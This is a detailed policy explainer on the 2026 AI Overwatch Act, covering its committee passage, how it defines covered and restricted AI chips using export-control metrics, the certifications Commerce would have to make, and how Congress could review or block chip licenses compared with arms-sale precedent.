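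Sacks did not explain which part was correct. Model Republic acknowledged that he may have meant only the argument about presidential authority, and a spokesperson did not respond when Reuters asked. Either way, a complaint from social media accounts now had the public support of Trump's adviser. The exchange was not a formal statement of the administration's position, and these reports of the dispute include no public comment by Trump on the bill.

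Anthropic declined to comment on the claims or the bill. But on January 20, Amodei told an audience in Davos, Switzerland, that the chip sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Amodei had a commercial interest in opposing the sales, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips.

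Nvidia's own public opposition was milder than the posts. In January Huang told Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet, that export control "has been assigned to Commerce for good reason" and that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty". He objected to a second reviewer and did not mention Democrats or a plot against Trump. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' request for comment before the vote.

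Mast replied to all of them. He wrote that Loomer's complaint "isn't a serious argument" but "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points to sell chips to China" (The Hill, 2026). In his reply to Sacks, he praised Trump for keeping Blackwell chips and the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China, and said the bill would "continue that momentum". He added that Sacks was free to advise the president in favor of H200 sales, but "I advise the opposite."

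Mast's reply to Huang was angrier. He tagged Nvidia's account, accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies, and offered to debate Huang "anytime, anywhere". The word "paid" stated as fact what Model Republic had only suspected. Chinese companies had expressed demand for millions of chips, but the January rule's cap was well below that.

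Supporters of the bill also lobbied, but under their own names. Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the objections. On the morning of the vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to vote yes. It quoted an estimate by Chris McGuire that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. The rule issued eight days earlier would have allowed less than a third of that number, by Khawam's estimate.

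### The substitute text of January 21

The committee met at ten o'clock on January 21. The meeting notice, reproduced in Hill Heat's *Markup of H.R. 4368, to authorize the Caribbean Basin Security Initiative* (2026), marked the AI Overwatch Act "ANS", short for an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text. Members adopted Mast's substitute without objection and then voted on that version.

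Its main addition came from a bipartisan agreement. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) described it as a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Meeks said the new tier of "restricted" chips would stop Blackwell sales for "at least two years". According to Khawam, officials would have to refuse every license for a restricted chip, and they could not change the thresholds that define one until 24 months after the administration gave Congress a required AI strategy. Two years therefore appears to be the earliest that officials could loosen the ban, not when it would end.

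The ban won Democratic support. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks supported the bill after the change, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Meeks made a large concession, because the rival bill from December would have prohibited H200 sales, while the January 21 text left them possible after notice to Congress. He told the committee that a direct prohibition would have been better, but that the text set up "robust guardrails" that would delay the sales and let Congress examine them.

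Republicans gave up less because the ban would have written into law a limit that the White House was already observing. Trump and Kratsios had both said that Blackwell chips would not go to China. But the ban would also have prevented Trump from changing course, as the administration had done with the H20 in 2025.

The substitute also changed the list of countries. Axios reported that the White House could now add to it. Khawam's account was more specific, saying that the secretary of state could designate any other country under an American arms embargo and that the text no longer named Venezuela. Mast said the administration had given "technical assistance" on the draft. Agencies often give committees such help on bills they do not support, so this did not mean the White House had dropped its objections.

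### The claim that the bill codifies the H200 rule

After the vote, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in a statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), that the bill "codifies important national security requirements" from the Commerce Department's H200 rule. BIS could drop the rule's conditions as quickly as it had adopted them, but if Congress codified them by writing them into a statute, only another law could remove them.

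Two of the rule's conditions, on American supply and on military use, have clear counterparts in the bill. The committee's summary of the December 18 version called for protecting the American supply of advanced chips and for "verifiable safeguards" against military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses. For the supply condition, the rule requires evidence from the exporter, while the bill, as FDD Action describes it, would have the Commerce Department certify that American customers will not face shortages.

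The word "codifies" makes more sense as a description of the bill's effect than of its origin. Mast's bill contained both ideas almost four weeks before BIS issued the rule, so it did not take them from the rule. But it would make permanent some conditions that the administration had since adopted on its own.

The claim was also politically useful because it let Republicans vote for the bill as an endorsement of Trump's safeguards, even though the rule's main purpose was to make H200 licenses easier to get and the bill's was to make them harder to get. According to Khawam, the January 21 text would have canceled licenses already issued under the rule.

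The same tension surfaced in the debate over the one contested amendment that Roll Call reported. Amo proposed adding a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that H200 chips were important and that selling them to China endangered national security. Mast objected that this would "disregard" the security conditions the bill placed on such sales, and the committee rejected the amendment on party lines. Mast's objection had some logic, since a bill that sets terms for selling the H200 implies that some sales could be acceptable. But many of the Republicans in the room had said much the same thing as the amendment, so they probably opposed it more because it would have put them on record against a specific decision by Trump.

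### The vote

Several Republicans used the debate to respond to the campaign on X. Warren Davidson of Ohio said that influencers had spread lies "at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists". Huizenga said people were "literally being paid to go and hold these opinions". Neither Axios nor Roll Call reported any evidence for these statements in its account of the meeting. Davidson's claim about foreign governments also went further than Model Republic's article.

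Mast again compared chips to weapons, saying that if the issue were only video games, Huang could sell to anyone. The committee then voted 42 to 2 in favor of the bill, with one member voting present. The two members who voted no and the one who voted present were all Republicans, so every Democrat who voted was in favor.

Darrell Issa of California, who voted present, was the only one of the three to give reasons at the meeting. "Congress is not a good regulator," he said, an objection similar to Huang's. He worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay chip production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. He also hoped the committee would revise the bill with the administration.

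McCormick and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no and did not speak. McCormick's vote is easy to understand given the remarks at the science hearing a week earlier, but Barr's reasons are unknown.

The campaign on X did not stop the bill in committee, and it may have backfired. One unnamed source told Reuters before the vote that the campaign had improved the bill's chances. The lopsided vote fits that account but does not confirm it, because the agreement on Blackwell chips would have brought in Democratic votes anyway. At the same meeting, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a less disputed bill, the China AI Power Report Act, which would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities.

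On the day of the vote, the AI Overwatch Act had 15 cosponsors, all Republicans. The list in *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a page on the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, later included three Democrats: Meeks, Kamlager-Dove and Brad Sherman of California. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had great influence over whether the bill would reach the full House, had not taken a position.

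## Which chips the bill covers

The text the committee approved on January 21 sorts AI chips into two groups. It would allow exports of a "covered integrated circuit" to a country of concern only after notice to Congress, and would ban exports of a "restricted integrated circuit" to such a country. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described the second group as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the definitions consist of control list codes, numerical limits and one date, and name no company or product.

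Mast's December 18 version defined only covered chips. The Senate version, S. 4456, introduced on April 30, 2026, gives the exact limits for both groups. Mast used the same definitions on June 27 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the annual defense bill. The numerical limits for covered chips are identical in all three texts.

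### How the export rules measure a chip

All three texts borrow two measurements, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, from entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The version of that entry published in the Federal Register (2025) gives this formula for TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step of most AI calculations. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count this step as two operations in their data sheets. A chip's TPP is therefore the trillions of operations per second listed on its data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a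 TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Many chips run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same result for both lengths. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Data sheets often advertise a second, higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The export rules count only the "dense" speed, without this shortcut. For the H200 the choice is decisive. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is twice the dense speed:

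dense: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

sparse: 3,958 × 8 = 31,664

The H200 is well below the bill's main limit of 21,000 for restricted chips based on the dense figure, but would be well above it based on the sparse figure.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, which have a three-dimensional design that all advanced processors now use, and excludes the memory stacked beside the dies. The H200 has one logic die of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

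If Nvidia cut a chip in half, each half would have half the TPP and half the area, so a density limit that covers the whole chip would also cover each half. Switching off some of the processing cores lowers the TPP without changing the chip's area, so the density falls too. Nvidia lowered both numbers this way when it made the H20 from the H100's design.

The April 30 text uses the two formulas as they stood on January 1, 2026. Without a fixed date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could change which chips the law covers by rewriting the formulas in its own regulation.

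### Covered chips

A chip can count as covered because of its classification or because of its specifications. The classification route takes in products under control list codes 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. It also takes in products under related codes and any that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". Under the specification route, a chip has to meet only one of these tests:

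- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two combined

The bill's three processing tests cover the same data center chips as entry 3A090 of the control list, but the bill merges that entry's stronger and weaker classes into one. The tests would bring no new chips under control. They would put the limits into law, so that BIS could not exempt a chip from congressional review by raising the thresholds on its own list.

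The bandwidth test is new, since entry 3A090 sets no such limit for processors. The bill does not define the two kinds of bandwidth, but the Bureau of Industry and Security defined both in its January rule. Under that rule, interconnect bandwidth is the total speed, in both directions, of a chip's connections to everything outside its package. Officials would probably apply these definitions, although the April 30 text does not require them to.

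#### The H20

The bandwidth test covers the H20, which all three processing tests miss. The chip does 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia built it on the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H200, so its density is about 2.9. The test that starts at a TPP of 2,400 requires a density of only 1.6, but the H20's TPP is 32 points too low. With about 1.4 percent more computing power, it would have met that test. Its TPP is high enough for the test that starts at 1,600, but that test requires a density of 3.2.

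Its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the bill's limit, so the H20 is a covered chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that the bill would let Nvidia and AMD keep shipping the H20 and the MI308, without a license, to buyers that the US government had not blacklisted. That would be true of the H20 if the bill had only its processing tests, but the article overlooks the bandwidth test. It also overlooks the license requirement that the administration imposed on both chips in April 2025. Khawam was more careful, writing that the H20 probably falls outside the processing tests but that the bandwidth test "may still capture it".

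#### What the wording might catch by accident

The bandwidth test applies to any data center chip with a "digital processing unit", a term the bill doesn't define. A large network switch chip, which routes data between servers, can move more than 50 terabits (over 6,000 gigabytes) per second. That is several times the interconnect limit, even though the chip does none of the calculations that train or run an AI model. If officials decided that a switch chip contains a digital processing unit, Congress would have to receive notice of every licensed sale of that chip to China.

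Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, raised a similar problem. A server CPU with 700 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,000 of interconnect bandwidth would reach the combined limit of 1,700, and the December 18 version had no exception for such chips. The April 30 text excludes "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units," unless they are graphics processors or similar products. This exclusion may not cover switch chips, which are not obviously microprocessors.

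It is also unclear whether the bill covers high-bandwidth memory. According to the Federal Register, entry 3A090 lists this memory alongside processors if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter. Read literally, the bill treats such memory as a covered chip when a company ships it on its own for use in data centers. The drafters may not have intended this, because another part of the bill calls the memory a "subcomponent" of covered chips.

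The definition also covers chips designed outside the United States. Under entry 3A090, a manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip it ships is a controlled data center chip. It can overcome the presumption with specifications from an approved or authorized designer or, for chips packaged under certain conditions, with an attestation that they have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If a Chinese company designed a powerful AI processor and TSMC made it, shipping it to China would probably count as exporting a covered chip.

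#### The data center exclusion

Both the December and April texts leave out chips that are "not designed or marketed for use" in data centers. This would exempt gaming cards, including those with Nvidia's Blackwell design, from notice to Congress however powerful they are. FDD Action (2026) described the restricted group as including "Blackwell-class chips", which is accurate only for the data center models. The control list is stricter and still covers gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, although the exporter may qualify for a license exception.

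The test depends on what the maker designed and marketed the chip for, regardless of how the buyer uses it. This could matter for the RTX Pro 5500, the graphics card that Chinese companies turned to in 2026. If Nvidia designed and marketed it only for workstations, the bill would not cover it, even if buyers put the cards in data centers. If Nvidia also marketed it for servers, coverage would depend on its TPP, density and bandwidth.

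The bill's definition also covers any data center product that contains a covered chip, such as a server with eight H200s.

### Restricted chips

Under the April 30 text, a restricted chip is a covered chip that meets at least one of three further conditions. The first is a TPP of 21,000 or more. The second is a density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. The third is that its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and that it meets any of the three processing tests for covered chips. The exclusions for CPUs and for chips not meant for data centers also apply here.

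The table applies the definitions to five chips, using the makers' dense 8-bit speeds. The B30A is a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China in 2025, with one logic die instead of the B200's two. Its figures are based on the assumption that it is exactly half a B200.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Status under the April 30 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
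| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, through bandwidth alone |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | About 9 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | About 22.5 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| Nvidia B30A | 2,250 × 8 = 18,000 | About 22.5 | About 4,000 | Restricted |

The densities of the MI325X and the two Blackwell chips are less certain than the other figures because they are based on estimated areas of 2,400 square millimeters for the MI325X's logic dies combined and 800 square millimeters for each Blackwell die.

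#### Why the line is at 21,000

The MI325X is only 81 points below the limit, while the H200 is about 25 percent below it and the B200 about 71 percent above. A limit meant only to separate the H200 from Blackwell could have been set almost anywhere between 16,000 and 36,000. The actual limit is just above the MI325X, which suggests that someone chose it to keep AMD's chip permitted.

That choice probably came from the administration. The bill's ban starts at the TPP where case-by-case review ends under the January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Unlike the rule, the bill's definition of a restricted chip has no limit on memory bandwidth. An older chip with modest computing power but very fast memory would therefore face a presumption of denial at BIS, while under the bill it would be covered but not restricted.

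#### The B30A and the density limit

If the B30A is half a B200, its TPP is 18,000, which is below the limit and not far above the H200's. The bill still covers it because of the density limit, but the margin is small. Its density would drop below 21 if the die were larger than 857 square millimeters, about the largest that standard chipmaking machines can print. The drafters may have chosen 21 for that reason.

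The B30A would probably be restricted under the TPP limit as well. TPP is based on a chip's highest result across all formats, and the B300, a later Blackwell chip, does 4-bit calculations much faster than the B200. Half a B300 would have a TPP of nearly 30,000.

#### The date rule

The TPP and density limits leave room for a chip designed to fall just below them. If Nvidia switched off 42 percent of a B200's computing power, the chip's TPP would be just under 21,000. Its density would drop to about 13, since the dies would stay the same size. The chip would fall below both limits and still have about a third more computing power than the H200.

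The date rule would restrict this chip anyway, because Nvidia would have first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and its TPP is above 4,800. Reducing the TPP to 4,799 would not help, because the density would still be about 3, well above the 1.6 threshold for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. Nvidia would have to reduce the TPP to below 2,400, which is less than 7 percent of the B200's computing power and about the level of the H20.

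Khawam concludes that under the January 21 text "future chips cannot be designed around the rules". That is slightly too strong for the definition in the April text, whose date rule uses the processing tests but not the bandwidth test. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density, and even faster memory, would be covered but not restricted. Like the H20, it could be very good at running trained models. Congress would still get notice of the sale. To avoid that too, the maker would have to keep memory bandwidth below 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's, giving up most of what made the H20 attractive.

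The rule also depends on what "first marketed" means, which the bill doesn't define. Chipmakers often re-release an existing processor with more or faster memory, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with better memory. If Nvidia did the same with the H200 in 2027, it could argue that the chip had been on the market since 2024, and BIS could answer that it was a new product. Nvidia would have a strong reason to contest that, since a new product could not go to China under any conditions.

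The date rule would restrict nearly every new data center AI chip, including some weaker than the H200, until officials gained the power to change the limits. Apart from chips caught only by the bandwidth test or by their classification, the covered group would consist of products already on the market at the start of 2026, which become less useful every year. FDD Action presented the ban as writing into law Trump's own prohibition on exporting the most capable chips. That is fair for Blackwell, but the date rule would also ban much less capable chips.

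BIS had put a similar cutoff date in the summary of its January rule but not in the regulation itself. The bill would turn the cutoff into a legal ban.

### Which buyers count

Whether a chip requires notice to Congress can depend on the buyer. All three texts apply to any buyer that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered there.

Suppose Alibaba sets up a subsidiary in Singapore to run a data center there. Even if the subsidiary has its own headquarters in Singapore, an H200 sale to it would require notice to Congress because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. A sale to an American company's Shanghai subsidiary would also require notice because the subsidiary is in China.

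An independent Singapore company with a few Chinese shareholders would not count, because the test is based on the parent company and sets no limit on Chinese ownership. A Chinese entrepreneur could also move a company's headquarters and its top holding company to Singapore. If the move were genuine, the test would not cover sales to the company's operations outside China, even if most of its engineers were still in Beijing. The bill defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company", so officials would have to decide when such a move was only on paper.

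BIS already requires licenses for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but under the bill only Congress could drop that requirement. The bill would also require the same notice for H200s whether Alibaba ran its data center in China or Singapore, though it would not remove the January rule's presumption of denial for Singapore.

The test applies to the company that receives the chips. If a Singapore company with no Chinese parent bought H200s and rented them to Alibaba over the internet, the sale would not require notice under this provision.

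### How the list of countries changed

The December 18 version listed "the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". The January 21 text dropped Venezuela, probably because American forces had captured Maduro on January 3, 2026.

That text kept the other five: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Under the April 30 and June 27 texts, the secretary of state can add only countries on the U.S. arms embargo list, Country Group D:5 in the export rules, as published on January 1, 2026. The secretary could not add a country newly embargoed after that date without a change in the law. A designation takes effect only after a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

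Venezuela and Belarus are both in group D:5, so the secretary could designate either. Without that designation, a company in Belarus would still need a BIS license to buy an H200, but Congress would have no right to advance notice. The secretary could not remove any of the five named countries, so taking China off the list would require an act of Congress.

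## How Congress would review a chip license

Suppose Congress has enacted a version of the AI Overwatch Act and an initial freeze on new licenses has ended. On March 1, 2027, Nvidia asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license to sell 100,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company for its data centers in China. Because the H200 is a covered chip but not a restricted one, BIS could license the sale after notifying Congress.

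The application would first go through the usual review by the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. If they agreed on time, they would finish by day 39, April 9. Under current law, BIS could then issue the license. Under the December 18 text, the April 30 text and the June 27 amendment, BIS would first have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees dual-use export controls. The two 2026 texts would also require BIS to send a copy of the proposed license.

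The notice would state the number of chips, their specifications, the final buyer or user, and all the license conditions. None of the three texts requires anyone to publish the notice, so the public might learn of the sale only if a member of Congress objected publicly.

Every license for a covered chip would need such a notice, whatever the value of the sale. For most countries, the arms-sale law that Mast used as a model requires notice only when a sale of major defense equipment reaches $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). At about $35,000 per chip, the 100,000 H200s would cost $3.5 billion, 250 times that threshold, but a server with eight H200s, worth less than $1 million, would also require notice under the chip bill. All three texts prohibit general licenses, which would let BIS approve a whole category of sales at once. If BIS approved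 the 100 extra applications a year that it predicted in January 2026, the committees would receive about two notices a week.

### What Commerce would have to certify

Under the January rule, most of the assurances about a sale come from the exporter. The AI Overwatch Act would require the head of BIS, in coordination with the other reviewing departments, to certify several things to Congress. BIS could not issue the license until 30 days after the committees received the certification. If officials could not truthfully certify those things, the sale would stop without a vote in Congress.

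| Subject | December 18, 2025 text | April 30 and June 27, 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Enforceable mechanisms ensure that it "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern | The same, and the US government has no information indicating such support |
| American supply | No harm to the availability of covered chips, and enough memory and other major components to meet all American demand | No harm to the defense industrial base, including the availability of covered chips and their components |
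| Computing power | No harm to the US advantage in installed processing power over the buyer's country | The same, and no harm to US technology leadership |
| National security | No separate certification | No harm to US national security |

#### The buyer

Read literally, the certification about the buyer is very hard to make because it covers both past and future conduct, and both direct and indirect support. A license condition that limits how the cloud company uses its new chips cannot change whether the company helped the Chinese military in the past. If the company had once hosted a surveillance system for the police, officials might be unable to certify the sale even though the new chips would go to a different data center.

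The 2026 texts make this harder by requiring the government to have "no information" of such support. The phrase covers every agency, including the intelligence services, and sets no minimum standard of reliability. Tencent's inclusion on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies would seem to count as such information. Mast called both Alibaba and Tencent military companies in the House Foreign Affairs Committee statement on the January vote. Washington had cleared H200 sales to both by May 2026, so the certification could rule out some of Nvidia's largest approved customers.

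BIS would also have to explain how the license conditions address China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, and any law that requires companies to help security agencies. For a Chinese cloud company, BIS would have to explain what happens if the authorities demand access to its computers, so a promise by the company not to serve the military would not be enough.

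#### American supply

The December 18 text would require BIS to certify that there is enough high-bandwidth memory to meet all American demand. During a shortage, BIS could not certify even a small sale, because one unfilled American order would make the statement false. Cass told the House committee in January 2026 that this memory was already scarce.

The test in the 2026 texts is only whether the license itself would harm American supply. Officials could argue that selling the 100,000 H200s would take no new memory from American buyers if the chips were already in a warehouse. If Nvidia still had to build them, officials would need to show that the memory and factory capacity could not go to American orders instead.

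#### The computing lead

A simple example shows the difficulty with the certification on computing power. Suppose American data centers have as much computing power as 10 million H200s, and Chinese ones as much as 1 million. The sale would raise China's total to 1.1 million:

lead before the sale: 10.0 − 1.0 = 9.0 million

lead after the sale: 10.0 − 1.1 = 8.9 million

As a ratio, the lead would fall from 10 to about 9.1. Any sale to a data center in China would reduce it at least slightly, so a literal reading would rule out every such sale. To approve the sale, officials would have to decide that small reductions do not count as harm, or that new chips in American data centers offset them. The texts don't define "advantage" or set a period over which to measure it. The invented order is also not especially small, since it equals more than a fifth of the domestic output implied by Khawam's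 figures for 2026.

If the same company put the chips in Singapore, they would not add to the processing power installed in China. The certification would then be easier to make, although the Chinese company could still use the chips.

#### Who could challenge a certification

The national security certification in the 2026 texts depends mostly on judgment. An official who believed that H200 sales strengthened American technology could sign it in good faith, though Pottinger would presumably consider it false.

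Congress would get material to test such claims. Under all three texts, BIS would have to attach the analyses behind its certifications and a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The assessment would include an alternative view from the director of national intelligence, "if applicable". If intelligence analysts disagreed with Commerce about the cloud company, the committees might find out before the license took effect.

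None of the texts provides a way to contest a certification. A lawsuit would be difficult because they would all add their provisions to the 2018 export control law, which exempts decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review. The strict wording would restrain officials who took it literally, but those determined to approve the sale could interpret it loosely, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop them.

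### The waiting period

If the committees received the notice on Monday, April 12, BIS could issue the license on May 12 at the earliest, a little over ten weeks after Nvidia applied. That wait would be in addition to the agencies' own review. If the departments disagreed and appealed, the application could take 90 days or more before the notice went out.

A congressional recess does not pause the review period for arms sales, and the chip texts do not pause it either. Congress usually leaves Washington for most of August, so the review period for a notice sent in late July could end before members returned. The December 18 text does not address this. Khawam describes a 60-day period during the summer recess in the January 21 text, and the April 30 and June 27 texts specify 60 days for any notice submitted from July 10 through September 7.

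The cutoff would give BIS a reason to hold any notice ready between August 10 and September 7 until September 8. A notice submitted on September 7 would allow approval on November 6, while one submitted a day later would allow it on October 8. The texts also make no allowance for the winter recess. If BIS sent a notice just before Christmas in an election year, the old Congress would end during the review, and opponents would have to reintroduce their resolution in the new one.

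The extension also fits poorly with the rest of the June 27 amendment. If the committees received the notice on July 15, one clause would bar BIS from approving the license for 60 days, until September 13, while another would bar BIS from issuing it for only 30 days, until August 14. BIS presumably could not issue a license it was not yet allowed to approve, so the longer wait would probably apply.

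However, the joint resolution appears only in the clause with the 30-day limit. Congress would have to enact it before August 14 for that clause to stop the license, even though BIS could not approve the sale for another month. A resolution enacted on August 20 could still stop the sale if its text prohibited the sale, since a joint resolution is a law. The mismatch looks like a drafting error, but the exporter could use it to argue that Congress had acted too late.

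### What it would take to block the sale

The December 18 text gives a resolution against a chip sale the same fast-track treatment as one against an arms sale. Under that procedure, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, a Senate committee has ten calendar days to report the resolution. If it does not, a senator who supports the resolution can move to take it away from the committee, and debate on that motion is limited to one hour. Debate on the resolution itself is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it, and it can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

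House members have less power than senators to force a vote. Once the Foreign Affairs Committee reports the resolution, it takes precedence over most other business, but neither the arms-sale law nor the December 18 text has a procedure for taking it out of committee. If the chair supported the sale, the resolution could stay there until the 30 days ran out.

The December 18 text also does not make clear which Senate committee would handle the resolution. It borrows the arms-sale procedure, which gives the Foreign Relations Committee ten days to act, but requires notices of chip sales to go to the Banking Committee.

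Even with the fast track, Congress would have little time to override a veto. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. To override a veto before May 12, Congress would have to send the resolution to the White House by about April 29. If a senator introduced it on April 13 and the committee used its full ten days, both chambers would have six days to pass it. They would then have to hold the override votes as soon as the veto arrived.

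#### The votes

A president who had just approved the sale would probably veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every seat is filled and everyone votes, the numbers are:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to pass the resolution | 218 of 435 | 51 of 100 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Votes that would save the veto | 146 | 34 |

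Both chambers would have to override the president's veto to block the sale, so 34 senators could preserve it even if the House voted unanimously against it. If the opposing party held 218 House seats and 50 Senate seats and voted together, an override would still need 72 House members and 17 senators from the president's party, about a third of that party in each chamber.

The committee's 42 to 2 vote in January 2026 was well above the two thirds needed to override a veto. But that vote was for a general procedure, and an override would require many members of the president's own party to reject a particular decision by the president after the White House had lobbied them.

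#### How the versions differ

The January 21 text also provided for a joint resolution, according to Khawam. The later versions weakened this part of the review:

| Provision | December 18, 2025 | April 30, 2026 (S. 4456) | June 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before BIS may approve | 30 days | 30 days, 60 in summer | 30 days, 60 in summer |
| Wait before BIS may issue | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
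| Joint resolution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fast track in Congress | Yes | No | No |

The June 27 amendment keeps the resolution but drops the fast track. It instead limits the licensing details a resolution may contain to the number and type of chips and the name of the final buyer or user. The rest of the application, such as the security arrangements at the buyer's data center, would stay out of a public document.

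Without the fast track, Senate opponents could filibuster the resolution. Ending debate takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes 67, so any coalition large enough to override could also defeat a filibuster. Losing control over the schedule matters more than the filibuster. Under the December 18 text, a few senators could force the whole chamber to take a public position on the 100,000 chips, whereas the June 27 amendment would let party leaders decline to bring up the resolution at all.

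S. 4456 would require BIS to send the same certifications and wait, but it does not provide for a joint resolution or any other special method for Congress to block the license. Members could still introduce an ordinary bill or joint resolution. In practice, this differs little from the June 27 amendment, because a resolution under that amendment would need the same votes as any other law and get no priority over other business.

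In either case, Congress could keep trying after the waiting period. According to the Congressional Research Service, a properly written law can block or change an arms sale until the buyer receives the goods. The same should be true of a chip sale, but Congress would have less time to act, because Nvidia could ship H200s from stock soon after getting a license, while fighter jets often take years to build and deliver.

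### The arms-sale precedent

Mast modeled the review on section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act. Under that law, the president must notify Congress 30 days before completing a major arms sale to most countries or licensing a private company to make one. The period is 15 days for NATO members and a few other close partners.

Congress created the review of arms sales in 1974. At first it could block a sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that a single chamber could not overturn an executive decision by its own vote, because such a measure must pass both chambers and be presented to the president. Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval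 Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022). The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale now need two thirds of each chamber to block it if the president disagrees.

Members had introduced 172 concurrent resolutions and 102 joint resolutions by early 2022. By April 2026 the number of joint resolutions had risen to 127, according to Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). The total of 299 matches Khawam's figure of about 300. Many of the resolutions concerned the same few sales, so far fewer deals were disputed.

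No joint resolution has blocked an arms sale. One became law, in 1985, and led President Ronald Reagan to postpone a large sale to Jordan. Giroti (2026) writes in *Made in the U.S.A* that Congress has never successfully asserted its power to prohibit or modify a sale.

#### The closest attempt

Congress came within one vote of blocking an arms sale in 1986. On April 8, President Reagan proposed selling Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale on May 6, and the House voted 356 to 62 against it the next day. Both majorities were well above the two thirds needed to override a veto.

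Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21 but removed the Stingers, the most controversial part of the package. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead. In the invented chip case, a president facing similar opposition might also make a concession to save the sale, such as cutting the order from 100,000 chips to 50,000 or choosing a less controversial buyer.

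Despite large majorities in both chambers, the dispute lasted 58 days from proposal to override vote. That is nearly twice the 30 days that all three chip texts allow for most of the year.

In 2019 the first Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for 22 arms transfers, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against them, and Trump vetoed all three. The override attempt with the most support in the Senate got 46 votes to 41 and needed 58. On April 15, 2026, the Senate rejected two resolutions against sales to Israel by 40 to 59 and 36 to 63, according to *Sen. Markey Statement on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

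#### Influence without a veto

Congress has more influence over arms sales than its record of blocking them suggests. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan won the Senate vote, 52 to 48, after making written commitments about the sale. Congress later required the president to certify, before delivering the aircraft, that those commitments had been met.

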